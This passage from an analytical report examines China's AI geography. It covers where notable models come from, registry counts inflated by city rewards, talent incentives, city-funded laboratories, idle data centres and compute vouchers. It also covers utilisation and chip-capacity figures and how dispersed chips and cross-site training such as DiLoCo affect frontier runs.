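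China's developers are still less concentrated than America's. The San Francisco Bay Area, which covers about as much land as the prefecture of Hangzhou, produced 74 of the 94 American models. Two American models picked at random have a 62 per cent chance of both coming from the Bay Area, while two Chinese models have about a 36 per cent chance of coming from the same city. A researcher in Hangzhou who wants to join a Beijing company has to move more than a thousand kilometres or persuade the company to open an office in Hangzhou. This dispersion is a disadvantage, but local incentives did not cause it.

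The number of models is only a rough measure of a city's AI capability. A developer that releases many versions, as Alibaba does, raises its city's total, and an excellent model counts the same as a merely good one. A developer's researchers may also work outside its headquarters city. DeepSeek, for example, has researchers in Beijing as well as Hangzhou, where it is based.

### Why cities report hundreds of registered models

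Local governments usually cite much larger numbers. Xinhua's *China unfolds AI landscape with diversified local strengths* (2026) reports that Beijing had registered 259 large models by 23 July 2026 and Shanghai 169 by the end of June. Shanghai has about two-thirds as many registered models as Beijing, but at most nine notable models to Beijing's 24.

China's registry of generative AI services exists to control what the public sees. Since 2023, companies have had to file a service with regulators before offering it to people in China. In *China's AI Landscape*, Qian analysed more than 6,000 records from the registry, updated to November 2025. Each developer's model family normally appears only once. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 share an entry, so the improvement that drew worldwide attention in January 2025 did not increase the number of entries. The registry also omits models that companies use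 only internally or offer only abroad.

Many registered models are unrelated to frontier AI. An entry may be an open model that a company has adapted to a particular job. Civil engineers at Tongji University registered CivilGPT for their field, and an information centre in Guangxi built a model for legal work between China and South-East Asia. Such models can be useful and need few chips.

Dozens of cities also offer firms between 500,000 and 5 million yuan for each model they register. Shanghai's Xuhui district raised its reward from 2 million yuan to 5 million between 2023 and 2025. A firm that spends a million yuan adapting someone else's model can profit from registering it before it has any customers. Officials then cite the number of registered models as a sign of innovation, although, as Qian points out, that number partly reflects what they paid.

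Qian argues that rewards of this size can influence where companies operate, and compares them with the cost of training. A reward of 5 million yuan is about $715,000, while DeepSeek put the cost of R1 at less than $300,000 and MiniMax spent about $535,000 on computing for its M1 model. The R1 and M1 figures cover only a last stage of training, in which an already trained model learns to reason. DeepSeek first had to train V3, at a cost of around $5 million in rented chips. A registration reward can pay for the last stage if a company already has a strong model, but most applicants don't have one.

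Hangzhou offers a larger prize of 50 million yuan ($7.1 million) for foundation models trained on more than 10 billion tokens, the word fragments developers use to measure text. The prize would cover the cost of the V3 training run. But the threshold is very low, since DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, nearly 1,500 times as many. A city that wanted to reward only serious developers would need a far higher threshold or would have to judge models by their performance.

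### Do local incentives move researchers?

The leading developers employ few people. MiniMax had 385 employees in September 2025, and Zhipu had fewer than 900 in June 2025. A country's frontier research may therefore depend on a few thousand specialists, and where they work matters more than the size of a city's AI workforce.

Official figures do not settle how many AI researchers each city has. Beijing's city government claimed in 2023 that the city had 60 per cent of the country's core AI specialists, and Shanghai has claimed a third of China's AI workers. The two cities are clearly counting different groups, since these shares would otherwise leave only 7 per cent for the rest of the country. Shanghai's total of about 250,000 must include many people who sell or install AI products. The origin of notable models is a better indication, and it suggests that most of the people who train frontier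 models work for companies in Beijing and Hangzhou, with smaller groups in Shanghai and Shenzhen.

Cities try to change this with bonuses, housing, research grants and tax refunds. Shenzhen's offers have been among the most generous. Under a scheme for the cities around Hong Kong, Shenzhen refunds income tax above 15 per cent to qualifying specialists from abroad. A specialist with a taxable income of 3 million yuan would owe about 1.17 million at national rates and 450,000 under the 15 per cent limit, so the refund is worth about 720,000 yuan a year. This could easily influence someone choosing between similar jobs in Shenzhen and Shanghai.

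Yet Shenzhen and all the other Chinese cities outside Beijing and Hangzhou together produced the remaining nine notable models, even though Tencent has its headquarters in Shenzhen. One reason may be that the refund reaches too few of the researchers that model developers hire. In 2025, Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford's Hoover Institution studied the researchers behind five DeepSeek papers and found that more than half had never left China to study or work. A programme for people returning from abroad would not have applied to them. DeepSeek has also hired many recent graduates, which favours cities with the best universities. The central government runs Tsinghua, Peking and Zhejiang universities, so cities can't attract them with a subsidy.

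Company shares probably attract researchers much more strongly than anything a city offers. When Zhipu listed, two partnerships held shares in it on behalf of about 450 current and former employees and consultants. Excluding the chairman and another executive director, their holdings were worth about HK$4 billion at the offer price, an average of around HK$9 million ($1.1 million) each, before subtracting anything they had paid for the shares. Senior researchers will have had much more than the average. By comparison, Shenzhen's best-known talent programme, the Peacock Plan, offered individuals between 1.6 million and 3 million yuan over several years.

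An incentive that draws researchers to a city may still do little for the country. China cannot train an experienced researcher within a year, so when several cities raise their offers, they are bidding for the same people. If Hangzhou offers a researcher in Beijing a million yuan more, either Beijing matches the offer and the researcher stays for higher pay, or the researcher moves and China has no more researchers than before. The country benefits only if the new job makes better use of the person, or if higher pay brings people back from abroad and persuades others to enter the field.

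Some evidence suggests that recruitment programmes can bring researchers back to China. Dongbo Shi, Weichen Liu and Yanbo Wang found in 2023 that China's national programme for young scientists abroad attracted strong researchers, though the very best tended to turn the offers down. Those who returned published more papers as team leaders than similar scientists who stayed overseas, largely because they had more funding and larger teams. The programme was national and covered many fields, so this is only indirect evidence about cities and AI, but it suggests that a city would do better to offer researchers a well-equipped team than a personal bonus. In AI, such a team needs access to a large computing cluster, which few cities can provide.

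### What city-backed laboratories contribute

Local governments have probably done more for frontier AI by funding laboratories than by investing in companies. Beijing's city government founded the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence in 2018 with support from the science ministry. In June 2021 the academy announced Wu Dao 2.0, a model with 1.75 trillion parameters. Tang Jie, a Tsinghua professor and co-founder of Zhipu, led the project. Yang Zhilin, who later founded Moonshot, also worked on it.

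Both of them co-wrote the 2021 paper that introduced GLM, the method after which Zhipu named its models, and the paper lists the academy as an affiliation. Also in 2021, a company that shares the academy's Chinese name, Zhiyuan, received Zhipu shares in exchange for intellectual property worth about 20 million yuan. Zhipu had apparently taken over technology developed at the academy or close to it. The exchange came three years before Beijing's AI fund bought shares in Zhipu, and it is the best evidence that a local government helped create a leading developer. Tsinghua deserves at least as much credit, because it trained and employed the founders.

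Some of the work was duplicated. Two months before Wu Dao 2.0, Peng Cheng Laboratory, which Shenzhen and Guangdong province support, presented a language model with 200 billion parameters that it had trained with Huawei on 2,048 of Huawei's own chips. Neither model became a widely used product. But large training runs were new in China, and two teams learned how to manage them, one of them on domestic chips that Chinese developers now need far more than they did then. Because the runs also used little computation by today's standards, a second team's experience was probably worth the money in 2021.

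The laboratories have since become less alike. Zhejiang Laboratory, which the provincial government founded in Hangzhou with Zhejiang University and Alibaba in 2017, has moved into areas such as computing on satellites. Shanghai AI Laboratory, founded in 2020, remains closer to the leading developers. It has trained its own family of general-purpose models, InternLM, which overlap with those of MiniMax and StepFun in the same city. But it built Intern-S1, a scientific model released in 2025, from one of Alibaba's open Qwen models, which saved most of the computation needed to train a new base model. The Shanghai laboratory has also published OpenCompass, a set of tools for testing language models that developers anywhere can use.

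Rivalry may lead a city to pay for public tools and researcher training even though many other places also benefit, because a famous laboratory brings prestige even when its graduates leave. A laboratory may also be tempted to train a very large model of its own for the prestige. In 2021, training such a model gave future founders experience they could not easily get elsewhere. Companies now provide that experience, and a laboratory that trains at the same scale has to compete with them for chips.

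## How rivalry decides where computing power is built

A city can order a data centre, unlike an experienced research team. State bodies in China spent 24.7 billion yuan on computing centres in 2024, about ten times as much as in 2023, according to a Reuters review of procurement documents carried by Malay Mail (2025). By June 2025 the industry ministry had licensed at least 7,000 computing centres. Many of them lacked customers, and more than 100 projects had fallen through in 18 months, compared with 11 in 2023.

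### From a local plan to an idle data centre

In May 2024 Jixi, a coal-mining city in China's far north-east, agreed with a construction company from the southern island of Hainan to build a data centre for 14 billion yuan. Pan reported in *China sees glut of AI data centres* that all the suppliers would be Chinese, including Tencent Cloud and the chip start-up Enflame. Few such projects are publicly documented from planning to use by customers, but projects in other cities show the later stages.

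A data centre suits an official who needs results within one term. Construction raises local output even if no one later uses the building. The host city mainly needs land and electricity, which a declining coal city has. An employee of a Chinese chip start-up told Pan that provincial governments gave little thought to how the centres would operate once built. Many builders assumed that government departments and state companies would be the customers.

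The money comes from local governments, state banks and companies in other industries. Jiujiang, a city in Jiangxi province, has a 2 billion yuan guidance fund and has already invested 1.085 billion, mainly in power and computing infrastructure, according to Zhang and Xu (2026). Bank of China announced a trillion yuan of funding for the AI industry in January 2025. Access to state loans attracted companies with little experience of AI, according to AIwire's *China's Race to Build AI Datacenters Has Hit a Wall* (2025), which summarizes an investigation by MIT Technology Review. Property investors needed somewhere to put their capital, and food producers and textile makers also entered the business.

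The project company then buys the chips, often on the seller's advice. Shan Zhiguang, a director at the State Information Centre, a government research body, warned in April 2024 that many places were building to suit their suppliers' sales plans rather than demand. Officials also signalled to many government-backed projects that they should prefer domestic chips. This helped Chinese chipmakers but reduced the number of possible customers, because domestic chips worked only with certain models, as a former manager at the AI company SenseTime told Pan.

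Most of the new centres planned to rent chips to companies training their own models. More than 140 companies registered in China in 2024 to build large models, but only about a tenth were still active at the end of the year. After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, many smaller firms gave up training from scratch and adapted its model instead. They still needed computing power to run the model, but they wanted it close to their users, and many of the new centres were in remote places.

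A small computing centre can do well if it finds work other than training frontier models. Lichuan, a mountain city in Hubei province, has one with a capacity of about 150 PFLOPS (0.15 EFLOPS). Xinhua reports that tourism services, government departments and a company that processes satellite data use more than 80 per cent of it. If the capacity refers to sixteen-bit operations, it equals about 150 H100s, which would have needed nearly two years to train DeepSeek-V3. A frontier developer would have no reason to rent a centre this small.

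When nobody rents the chips, the owner can try to sell them. "Everyone seems to be selling, but there aren't many buyers," one person in the industry said in the MIT Technology Review investigation, as TechSpot reported. Some centres rent out rack space or store data instead.

Most data centres, like the car factories in a price war, lose less by staying open than by closing. Suppose a centre buys 1,000 H100-class chips for 210 million yuan and writes them off over five years, at 42 million a year. Power and staff cost another 10 million a year, and each chip rents for 14 yuan an hour. With a quarter of its capacity rented, the centre earns about 31 million yuan a year and loses 21 million. If it closed and could not sell the chips, it would lose 42 million a year. A private owner with a bank loan may still run out of money, but a local state company can usually continue, so its chips stay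 where they are.

### Eastern Data, Western Computing

Before the AI boom began, Beijing had tried to decide where data centres should go. In February 2022 it launched Eastern Data, Western Computing, a programme to move data processing from the crowded coast to inland regions with cheap land, cool weather and plentiful renewable power. It designated eight hubs containing ten clusters where data centres were supposed to be concentrated. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) describes the programme and its results.

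| Hub | Clusters |
|---|---|
| Beijing–Tianjin–Hebei | Zhangjiakou |
| Yangtze River Delta | Yangtze River Delta demonstration zone, Wuhu |
| Guangdong–Hong Kong–Macao | Shaoguan |
| Chengdu–Chongqing | Tianfu, Chongqing |
| Inner Mongolia | Horinger |
| Guizhou | Gui'an |
| Gansu | Qingyang |
| Ningxia | Zhongwei |

The programme was partly a response to existing overbuilding. Wang Jiandong of the State Information Centre told China Securities Journal (2022) that one of its original aims was to fill empty server racks in central and western China. But being named a hub also gave places a reason to build more. Qingyang, a city in Gansu, started seven projects worth 1.98 billion yuan in the first half of 2022 and planned to add 150,000 standard racks by the end of 2023.

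Direct investment in the eight hubs had passed 43.5 billion yuan by June 2024. The three state telecoms companies, Huawei, Tencent and several banks all put facilities in them. Targets grew faster than investment. Ningxia had 31 EFLOPS at the end of 2024, yet government documents there set a target of 800 EFLOPS by 2027 for the city of Zhongwei alone. That is more than a third of national capacity in June 2026.

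Distance matters much less for training a model than for answering users. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, or about 60 terabytes of text at roughly four bytes per token. A one-gigabit-per-second line could move that text from Shanghai to Guizhou in less than six days. Such a line costs about 160,000 yuan a month, which is trivial compared with the cost of the training run. But for work that constantly sends data back and forth, the line can account for three-quarters of the total cost.

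The programme aimed for a delay of no more than 20 milliseconds between east and west. Light in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a direct route of 2,000 kilometres takes about 10 milliseconds, half the target. But many routes were indirect. Some data from Qingyang went west to Lanzhou and then south-east to Xi'an, although China Securities Journal had reported a direct link to Xi'an in 2022.

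Cheap electricity also matters less than local plans assumed. Solar power can sell for as little as 0.19 yuan per kilowatt-hour in the west, compared with up to 0.43 in parts of the east, according to The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn't enough*. If each of the 1,000 chips in the earlier example draws 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, the western centre saves about 2.9 million yuan a year at those prices. That is less than the 3.5 million yuan of chip value it wastes in one month without customers. A western centre therefore gains from its cheap power only if it stays almost as busy as an eastern one. Domestic chips use more power for the same work, which makes the saving larger, but not enough to make up for leaving most of the centre idle.

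Provinces outside the programme also built data centres. Shaanxi was not one of the hubs but has cheap power and hoped to become one later. It built 22 large data centres and three industrial parks for data companies, with subsidies. Xinjiang was not on the original list either, yet it received most of the 12.4 billion yuan that state bodies invested in computing centres in the first half of 2025. One project there, in a city 50 kilometres from Kazakhstan, has a budget of 2.3 billion yuan and a planned capacity of 5,000 PFLOPS.

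The eastern provinces had little reason to cooperate because, as with other kinds of import substitution, a province gains more from building its own computing capacity than from renting chips in the west. To change this, Wang proposed that eastern and western cities share the tax revenue and the credit for economic output.

Nearly 90 per cent of China's AI computing capacity was in the eight hubs by June 2026, according to a government data institute cited by Internet Info Agency (2026). This figure overstates the success of central planning, because the hubs include the regions around Beijing, Shanghai, Shenzhen and Chengdu, where companies would have built data centres anyway. Most of China's richest cities can build data centres locally and still count as part of a hub.

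### How cities outbid each other with vouchers

The central planning commission first encouraged compute vouchers in December 2023, and cities including Beijing, Shanghai, Shenzhen, Hangzhou and Chengdu then issued them. Beijing's city government refunds at most 40 per cent of a bill. According to American Affairs, Hangzhou refunds up to 60 per cent, and Shanghai refunds up to 80 per cent of training fees.

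For a company that needs many chips, the limit on each voucher matters more than the share of the bill it covers. If Hangzhou pays 60 per cent, its largest voucher, about $1.1 million, runs out once a company's bill reaches $1.8 million, and the company pays the full price after that. A standard voucher of $200,000 runs out at a bill of between $330,000 and $670,000. Vouchers can therefore influence where a start-up rents its first chips, but they hardly affect where Alibaba or DeepSeek trains a large model.

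City budgets for vouchers are hard to compare. Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia, sets aside 50 million yuan a year, according to Lian (2026). If the equivalent of an H100 rents for 14 yuan an hour, this would pay half the rent on less than 1 per cent of the city's 125,000 PFLOPS of computing power. American Affairs puts Hangzhou's programme at 10 billion yuan over four years, which is probably ten times the true figure. At 2.5 billion yuan a year, the programme would be fifty times the size of Hohhot's and exceed what all state bodies spent on building computing centres in 2023.

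Higher vouchers help developers when there are idle chips. Suppose an hour of computing costs 100 yuan and every city's vouchers cover 30 per cent, so developers pay 70. All the cities then raise their vouchers to 50 per cent. If many chips are idle, the price stays near 100, developers pay about 50 and more of the chips get used. If every suitable chip is already busy, owners can raise the price to 140, so developers still pay 70 and the extra public money goes to the owners. A city with idle domestic chips can gain from offering vouchers for them, but cities that compete for time on the best clusters mostly drive up the rent.

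The richest cities can afford the best terms, which works against Eastern Data, Western Computing. The Strategist found that Beijing, Shanghai and Chengdu offered more favourable vouchers than western cities such as Kunming. Local governments in the east were paying companies to keep their computing work there, while the national government was asking them to send it west.

Some local governments in western China have changed what they pay for. Zhongwei now rewards the builder of a data centre only after it has found customers and installed their equipment. Sinolytics' *China's AI compute centers* reports that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia pay up to half of the electricity bill for large centres that use domestic chips. This subsidy reduces the cost of running the chips but does little to bring in customers.

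### Shatian and Jiashan

Towns and counties have continued to announce large projects. In July 2026 Shatian, a coastal town in the Guangdong city of Dongguan, presented a plan to spend 100 billion yuan ($14.7 billion) by 2030 on a computing park on 9,000 acres of a barren island. Chen (2026) reported in *Backlash vs boom* that small places like Shatian were winning new investment that some major cities had wanted. The planned spending is four times what all state bodies in China spent on computing centres in 2024. Actual spending may fall far short of the plan, as it did at Hongxin, the failed Wuhan chipmaker, which spent about an eighth of its announced budget.

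Jiashan, a county in Zhejiang next to Shanghai, is further along. According to Chen, the first phase of its new 5-billion-yuan data centre is already open and provides 15,000 PFLOPS, half the planned total. Local officials say they designed it for training the next generation of AI models and for drug development. If the county measured that capacity at sixteen-bit precision, the first phase would equal about 15,000 H100s, three times as many as would be needed to train Qwen3-Max in 90 days. If it used the method that gives the highest figure, the first phase would equal about 3,800.

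A county's data centre may therefore be large enough for frontier training. Jiashan is also in the Yangtze River Delta demonstration zone, one of the ten national clusters, and is close to Shanghai's engineers and customers. Shatian is in a hub region but outside that hub's designated cluster, Shaoguan, which is about 200 kilometres further north. The effect on frontier AI depends on whether a leading developer rents the whole centre or the operator divides it among hundreds of local users. Neither place has announced a leading developer as its main customer.

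### What the utilisation figures measure

Published utilisation rates for China's data centres range from less than 5 per cent to more than 80 per cent. Hardly any two of these rates measure the same thing, although together they appear to show a glut followed by a recovery.

| Period | Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 38% | Capacity in use at data centres of all kinds |
| 2024 | Under 5% | Use of ordinary processors in privately held servers |
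| Early 2025 | Up to 80% idle | Newly built computing resources without users |
| Spring 2025 | 34–41% | Racks in use in three western clusters |
| July 2025 | 20–30% | Four people's estimates for an overbuilt sector |
| June 2026 | 71.4% | Racks filled at computing centres nationwide |

The Chinese Academy of Engineering provided the 2022 figure and compared it with a global level of 60 per cent, according to the South China Morning Post's *China's hi-tech push for computing power, AI gains must overcome glaring shortcomings*. That was the year before the AI building boom, so most of the capacity was for websites, storage and ordinary business software. The figure of under 5 per cent also concerns ordinary processors, so it is no guide to AI chips.

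The claim that up to 80 per cent was idle came from the Chinese press and reached foreign readers through MIT Technology Review. It applied only to new centres, which are often empty when they open. The range of 20 to 30 per cent came from four unnamed people who spoke to Reuters. The Strategist later gave the same range, but only for "some" western centres. Hanso cites more precise figures from a Beijing trade association for the Gui'an, Qingyang and Zhongwei clusters, but these are based on racks.

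The ministry's figure of 71.4 per cent also measures rack space. Xinhua's Chinese report (2026) called it *shangjialü*, the share of rack space that holds equipment. CCTV News' *MIIT Unveils Latest Developments in Computing Power, Humanoid Robots, and Next-Generation Communications* (2026) translated this as "overall rack utilization rate". Xinhua's English service then left out the word "rack", so its readers could easily conclude that China's computing centres were working at 71.4 per cent of capacity.

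A rack counts as filled even if its servers are idle. Suppose servers fill 71.4 per cent of a centre's racks, customers rent half of those servers, and the rented servers are busy 70 per cent of the time. The centre then uses 25 per cent of its potential capacity (0.714 × 0.5 × 0.7). The ministry's figure for 2026 and the Reuters estimate for 2025 could therefore both be true of the same data centre at the same time.

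Even a busy chip runs below its full speed, because it spends much of its time waiting for data from memory or other chips. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT, 2025), the industry ministry's research institute, found that 40 to 50 per cent of the chips' theoretical maximum is a good result for training on Chinese clusters. At 40 per cent, the centre in the example would do a tenth of the useful work it could do in theory.

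### Has demand absorbed the surplus?

The rise from 38 to 71.4 per cent does not show that it has, because the measure changed. The government's goal of filling 60 per cent of racks by 2023 is a better comparison, and the country as a whole had clearly passed it by 2026. Meanwhile, the number of racks had grown from more than 6.5 million in 2022 to about 13.7 million at the end of 2025, so companies had certainly installed a great deal of equipment.

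Demand for AI has also grown enormously. People and businesses in China used about 100 billion tokens a day at the beginning of 2024 and more than 140 trillion by March 2026, according to official figures in CAICT's 2026 report on computing services. Suppose every token passed through a model that uses 37 billion parameters at a time, as DeepSeek-V3 does. Each parameter requires about two operations per token:

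2 × 37 billion × 140 trillion ≈ 1.0 × 10^25 operations a day

An H100 running at 20 per cent of its maximum speed, a plausible rate for answering users, completes about 1.7 × 10^19 operations a day. At that rate, processing the tokens of March 2026 would take about 600,000 H100s, around a third of the country's official capacity at the time. The same calculation for early 2024 gives about 430 chips. The real numbers are probably lower, because many models are smaller than the one assumed here and developers reuse earlier calculations. Still, in two years the share of China's computing power needed to run AI models has grown from almost nothing to a large part of the total.

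Industry accounts from the summer of 2026 also suggest that computing power is in short supply. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* reports that Chinese practitioners described the shortage as a real constraint, and BOFIT's *China finds its stride in global artificial intelligence race* (2026) describes compute as scarce. Such accounts would be unlikely if most of the country's good chips were still idle.

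But the new demand has not necessarily reached the centres that stood empty in 2025. CAICT wrote that November that utilisation varied widely and that centres led by local governments or their companies still needed to become more useful. A company that serves millions of users wants recent chips, fast connections and an operator who can fix problems at night. An old centre with two incompatible kinds of domestic chip offers none of these. Exceptions include Lichuan and a centre in Ningbo, which have both reported utilisation above 80 per cent, but CAICT presented them as models for others to follow.

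Most likely, demand has absorbed much of the capacity that large users want, while many small or remote centres remain underused. Beijing could settle the matter by publishing the share of hours that AI chips are in use for each type of owner. The ministry has begun to monitor computing centres automatically, so it may soon have the data.

### How many chips 2,185 EFLOPS represents

China had 2,185 EFLOPS of what officials call intelligent computing capacity at the end of June 2026. The number of chips this represents depends on numerical precision and sparsity. A chip that supports sparsity can skip half of the calculations when half of a model's numbers are zero in a regular pattern, which doubles its advertised speed. Developers rarely use sparsity in training, so the "dense" speed, measured without it, is the better guide.

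| How the H100's speed is counted | Speed per chip | H100s equal to 2,185 EFLOPS |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, dense | 989 TFLOPS | 2.2 million |
| 16-bit with sparsity, or 8-bit dense | 1,979 TFLOPS | 1.1 million |
| 8-bit with sparsity | 3,958 TFLOPS | 550,000 |

(A TFLOPS is a thousandth of a PFLOPS.)

Xinhua's Chinese-language report on the ministry's announcement gave the precision as FP16 (sixteen-bit). CAICT used the same precision for its June 2025 figure of 788 EFLOPS, and the increase from that figure to the ministry's total exactly matches the 177 per cent growth the ministry stated. This rules out the lowest estimate. Neither source mentioned sparsity, but chip sales suggest that the official total leaves it out. Suppliers shipped about 2.7 million AI accelerator cards in China in 2024 and, according to SemiWiki's *Beijing pushes domestic chips over foreign tech to cut dependence*,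 about 4 million in 2025. If those cards provided all of China's 1,590 EFLOPS at the end of 2025, they would average 237 TFLOPS each. That is about a quarter of an H100's dense speed, which is reasonable for a mixture of domestic chips and the weaker models that Nvidia made for China.

China's chips therefore most likely have the combined speed of about 2.2 million H100s. It has far more chips than that, but most are much slower. China Mobile's centre in Harbin, for example, has 18,000 domestic chips with a combined capacity of 6.93 EFLOPS, equal to about 7,000 H100s. In June 2026, the ministry counted 52 centres with more than 10,000 AI cards each. At the average speed of 237 TFLOPS, 10,000 cards equal only 2,400 H100s. That is enough for a 90-day training run on the scale of DeepSeek-V3, but half of what Qwen3-Max would need.

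Older and local figures are harder to interpret. The national total of 268 EFLOPS for September 2024 was measured at 32-bit precision, at which chips perform fewer operations per second, and it included ordinary computing. Hanso's figures for individual hubs mix 16-bit and 32-bit numbers, and many have no stated precision, so they can't be used to rank the hubs by capacity.

Reported computing power also depends on what officials count. For 2022, CAICT's 2023 white paper on computing power gave a total of 180 EFLOPS when it counted data centres in operation and 302 when it counted equipment shipped over six years. Two official bodies' totals still differed by about 10 per cent in June 2026, when the data institute's was 2,400 EFLOPS. The official total also doubled in the second half of 2025, from 788 to 1,590 EFLOPS. That increase would have taken 3.4 million new cards at 237 TFLOPS each,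 nearly as many as suppliers shipped in the whole year. Newer cards are faster than average, so fewer would have been needed, but part of the increase probably came from counting more sites.

### Who owns the chips

The argument that local rivalry scatters China's computing power depends on how much of that power local governments control. Their mistakes hardly matter to the leading developers if they hold 5 per cent of the chips, but could be the main reason for the shortage if they hold half.

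No good public figure shows how China's AI chips are divided among their owners. Epoch AI tracks the ownership of AI chips worldwide and lists the large American companies by name, but its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) groups all Chinese buyers together. CAICT reported in 2026 that the supply of computing power was dispersed among owners and regions, but gave no shares. It named Alibaba, Huawei, Tencent, China Telecom and China Mobile as the leading providers of computing services. Baidu and Huawei have more than 70 per cent of the market for cloud services on domestic chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's GPU cloud consolidates around Baidu and Huawei*, but this excludes the computing power that companies use themselves.

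China's market for AI computing was worth $19 billion in 2024, or about 137 billion yuan, according to the research firm IDC. The 24.7 billion yuan that Reuters found in procurement documents equals 18 per cent of this. For 2023 and 2024 together, the share is about 13 per cent. These estimates are rough because the procurement figures include buildings and power equipment, and may include some purchases by central bodies, all of which would make the share too high. The figures probably also miss many purchases by companies that local governments own, which would offset some or all of this error.

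In early 2025 ByteDance alone planned to spend $20 billion on chips and data centres, nearly six times as much as state bodies had spent the year before, though some of ByteDance's centres are abroad. Internet companies account for 53 per cent of AI computing use in China and government for 9 per cent, according to figures that CAICT cites. A reasonable guess is that local government projects hold between a tenth and a third of China's AI computing capacity, and that technology companies and telecoms operators hold most of the rest.

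Counting local centres overstates their importance. The city of Wuxi runs a platform that brings together 20 computing centres with a total capacity of 3,555 PFLOPS, an average of 178 each. If all of the roughly 500 AI data centres announced in 2023 and 2024 were that size, they would make up only 4 per cent of national capacity. The few very large local projects matter much more. Jiashan's centre, once complete, will have as much capacity as about 170 average Wuxi centres.

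Local governments also have more influence than ownership suggests. China Mobile belongs to the central government and Baidu to private shareholders, but a city can use land, cheap power and permits to persuade either company to build there. Baidu has put computing centres in Yangquan, Shenyang and Yancheng, none of which is a leading centre of AI research. But much of Hohhot's computing capacity belongs to telecoms operators and banks that decide for themselves how to use it.

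The amount of computing power sitting idle depends heavily on local government projects' share of the national total, which is uncertain. If these projects use a quarter of their capacity, in line with the estimates from 2025, a tenth of the total would leave 7.5 per cent of China's computing power idle, equal to about 165,000 H100s. A third would leave 25 per cent idle, equal to about 550,000. Even the smaller number is slightly more than a 90-day training run on the scale of Grok 4 would need. But the idle capacity would be mostly weaker chips of several incompatible kinds, spread over hundreds of sites.

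## What dispersed computing power costs a frontier training run

China's idle chips would be enough for a very large training run if they could all work together. According to MERICS's *China’s AI development model in an era of technological deglobalization*, Zhang Yunquan, a computer scientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, complained in 2024 that the rush to build rival models had dispersed the country's computing power and delayed a national model. Whether the complaint is fair depends on how much a training run loses when its chips are far apart, and on whether China would have enough chips if they were all in one place.

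### Why chips in different cities are not one cluster

A large model does not fit on one chip, so developers split each copy across many chips, which repeatedly exchange intermediate results while processing a batch of text. Developers also run many copies at once, each on different text. At the end of every step, each copy has a list of proposed adjustments, one number for each parameter, and the copies must average their lists before the next step can begin.

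Splitting a single copy of a model between two cities is impractical. An H100 can exchange up to 900 gigabytes a second with the other chips in its server, and a short message takes a few millionths of a second. Ulanqab, a city in Inner Mongolia about 240 kilometres from Beijing, has an unusually good fibre link to the capital. Each fibre pair carries 1,000 gigabytes (8,000 gigabits) a second, and a signal takes 4.2 milliseconds to make the round trip, according to *How a remote steppe in Inner Mongolia became the beating heart* (2026). One pair therefore carries about as much data as one chip's connections, with a delay hundreds of times longer.

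Putting complete copies of the model in each city is more practical, because the cities then need to exchange their lists only once per step. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, so a list with two bytes per parameter takes up about 1.34 terabytes. DeepSeek's published settings imply that a training step took about 20 seconds. The table shows how long a step would have taken if DeepSeek had split the same chips between two sites and the chips had waited for each exchange to finish.

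| Link between the sites | Time to send the list | Total time per step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 3 hours | 3 hours |
| 100 gigabits per second | 107 seconds | 127 seconds |
| 8,000 gigabits per second | 1.3 seconds | 21 seconds |

The run's 235,000 or so steps would have taken about 80 years over the slowest link, but the fastest link would have made the run only about 7 per cent longer than it was. The price of capacity is therefore a bigger obstacle than distance. The rate for a single line from Shanghai to Guizhou is 160,000 yuan a month for each gigabit. At that rate, 100 gigabits would cost 16 million yuan a month, while the chips for the whole run cost only about 35 million yuan. Large buyers pay less per gigabit, and companies that own their fibre pay even less.

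The delay takes up a greater share of each step in larger clusters. Ten times as many chips would finish the same calculations in about 2 seconds, so even a 1.3-second exchange would make each step two-thirds longer. Larger models also have longer lists to send. An industry analyst cited in Global Times' *DeepSeek plans to raise $15b in new funding round* (2026) expects most leading Chinese models to have 5 to 8 trillion parameters in 2027. A list for 5 trillion parameters would take 10 seconds to send over one of Ulanqab's fibre pairs.

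Mixing chip types causes further losses, because every chip has to wait for the slowest. If a developer divides a job equally between 1,000 fast chips and 1,000 that are half as fast, the fast chips sit idle half the time, and all 2,000 do no more work than the fast ones could alone. The developer can give the slower chips less work, but this requires software that runs well on both kinds. Epoch AI describes the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone, poorly documented and unstable, and each manufacturer has its own. The Strategist names these incompatible designs as one reason China's data centres do not form a single network.

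A company avoids all of these problems when it rents the whole of one distant cluster, because the constant exchanges stay inside the building. American Affairs gives the example of a start-up in Shanghai that trains its models in Inner Mongolia. A remote cluster can be as useful for training as one in Shanghai, but ten clusters in ten cities are much less useful than one cluster ten times the size.

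### Training across several sites

American companies have begun to split the training of a model between sites. Google trained its largest Gemini model across several data centres in 2023, and the copies of the model still averaged their gradients at every step. Google now has groups of campuses around Omaha and Columbus. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* describes training across campuses as a growing focus for the industry. Microsoft has built a fibre network to link its Fairwater sites in Atlanta and Wisconsin, which are about 1,000 kilometres apart.

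These companies control the fibre and can choose compatible chips for every site. Their sites are also huge. By the spring of 2026, each of the two Fairwater sites had the computing power of more than 350,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI. Linking two such sites is much easier than linking several hundred sites that each have the power of a few hundred H100s.

Sites can also exchange data less often. In 2023 Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a method called DiLoCo, in which each site trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before the sites average their changes. With eight groups of chips, it matched ordinary training while exchanging 500 times less data. If DeepSeek-V3's two imaginary sites averaged their changes once every 500 steps, the run would take about 1 per cent longer over a line of 100 gigabits per second, instead of six times longer.

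DeepMind researchers improved the method in 2025. One version sends parts of the model in turn while training continues, so the link needs less peak capacity. Tests with models of up to 10 billion parameters suggested that the method worked better, relative to ordinary training, as models grew.

Prime Intellect, an American start-up, had already used a version of DiLoCo to train a model with 10 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, using machines on three continents. The run took about 6 × 10^22 operations (six per parameter per token), less than a fiftieth as many as DeepSeek-V3 and about an eight-thousandth as many as Grok 4. The method could still reduce the quality of a much larger model, because copies of the model that train separately for hundreds of steps diverge. A developer with enough chips for only one large run a year may not want to take that risk.

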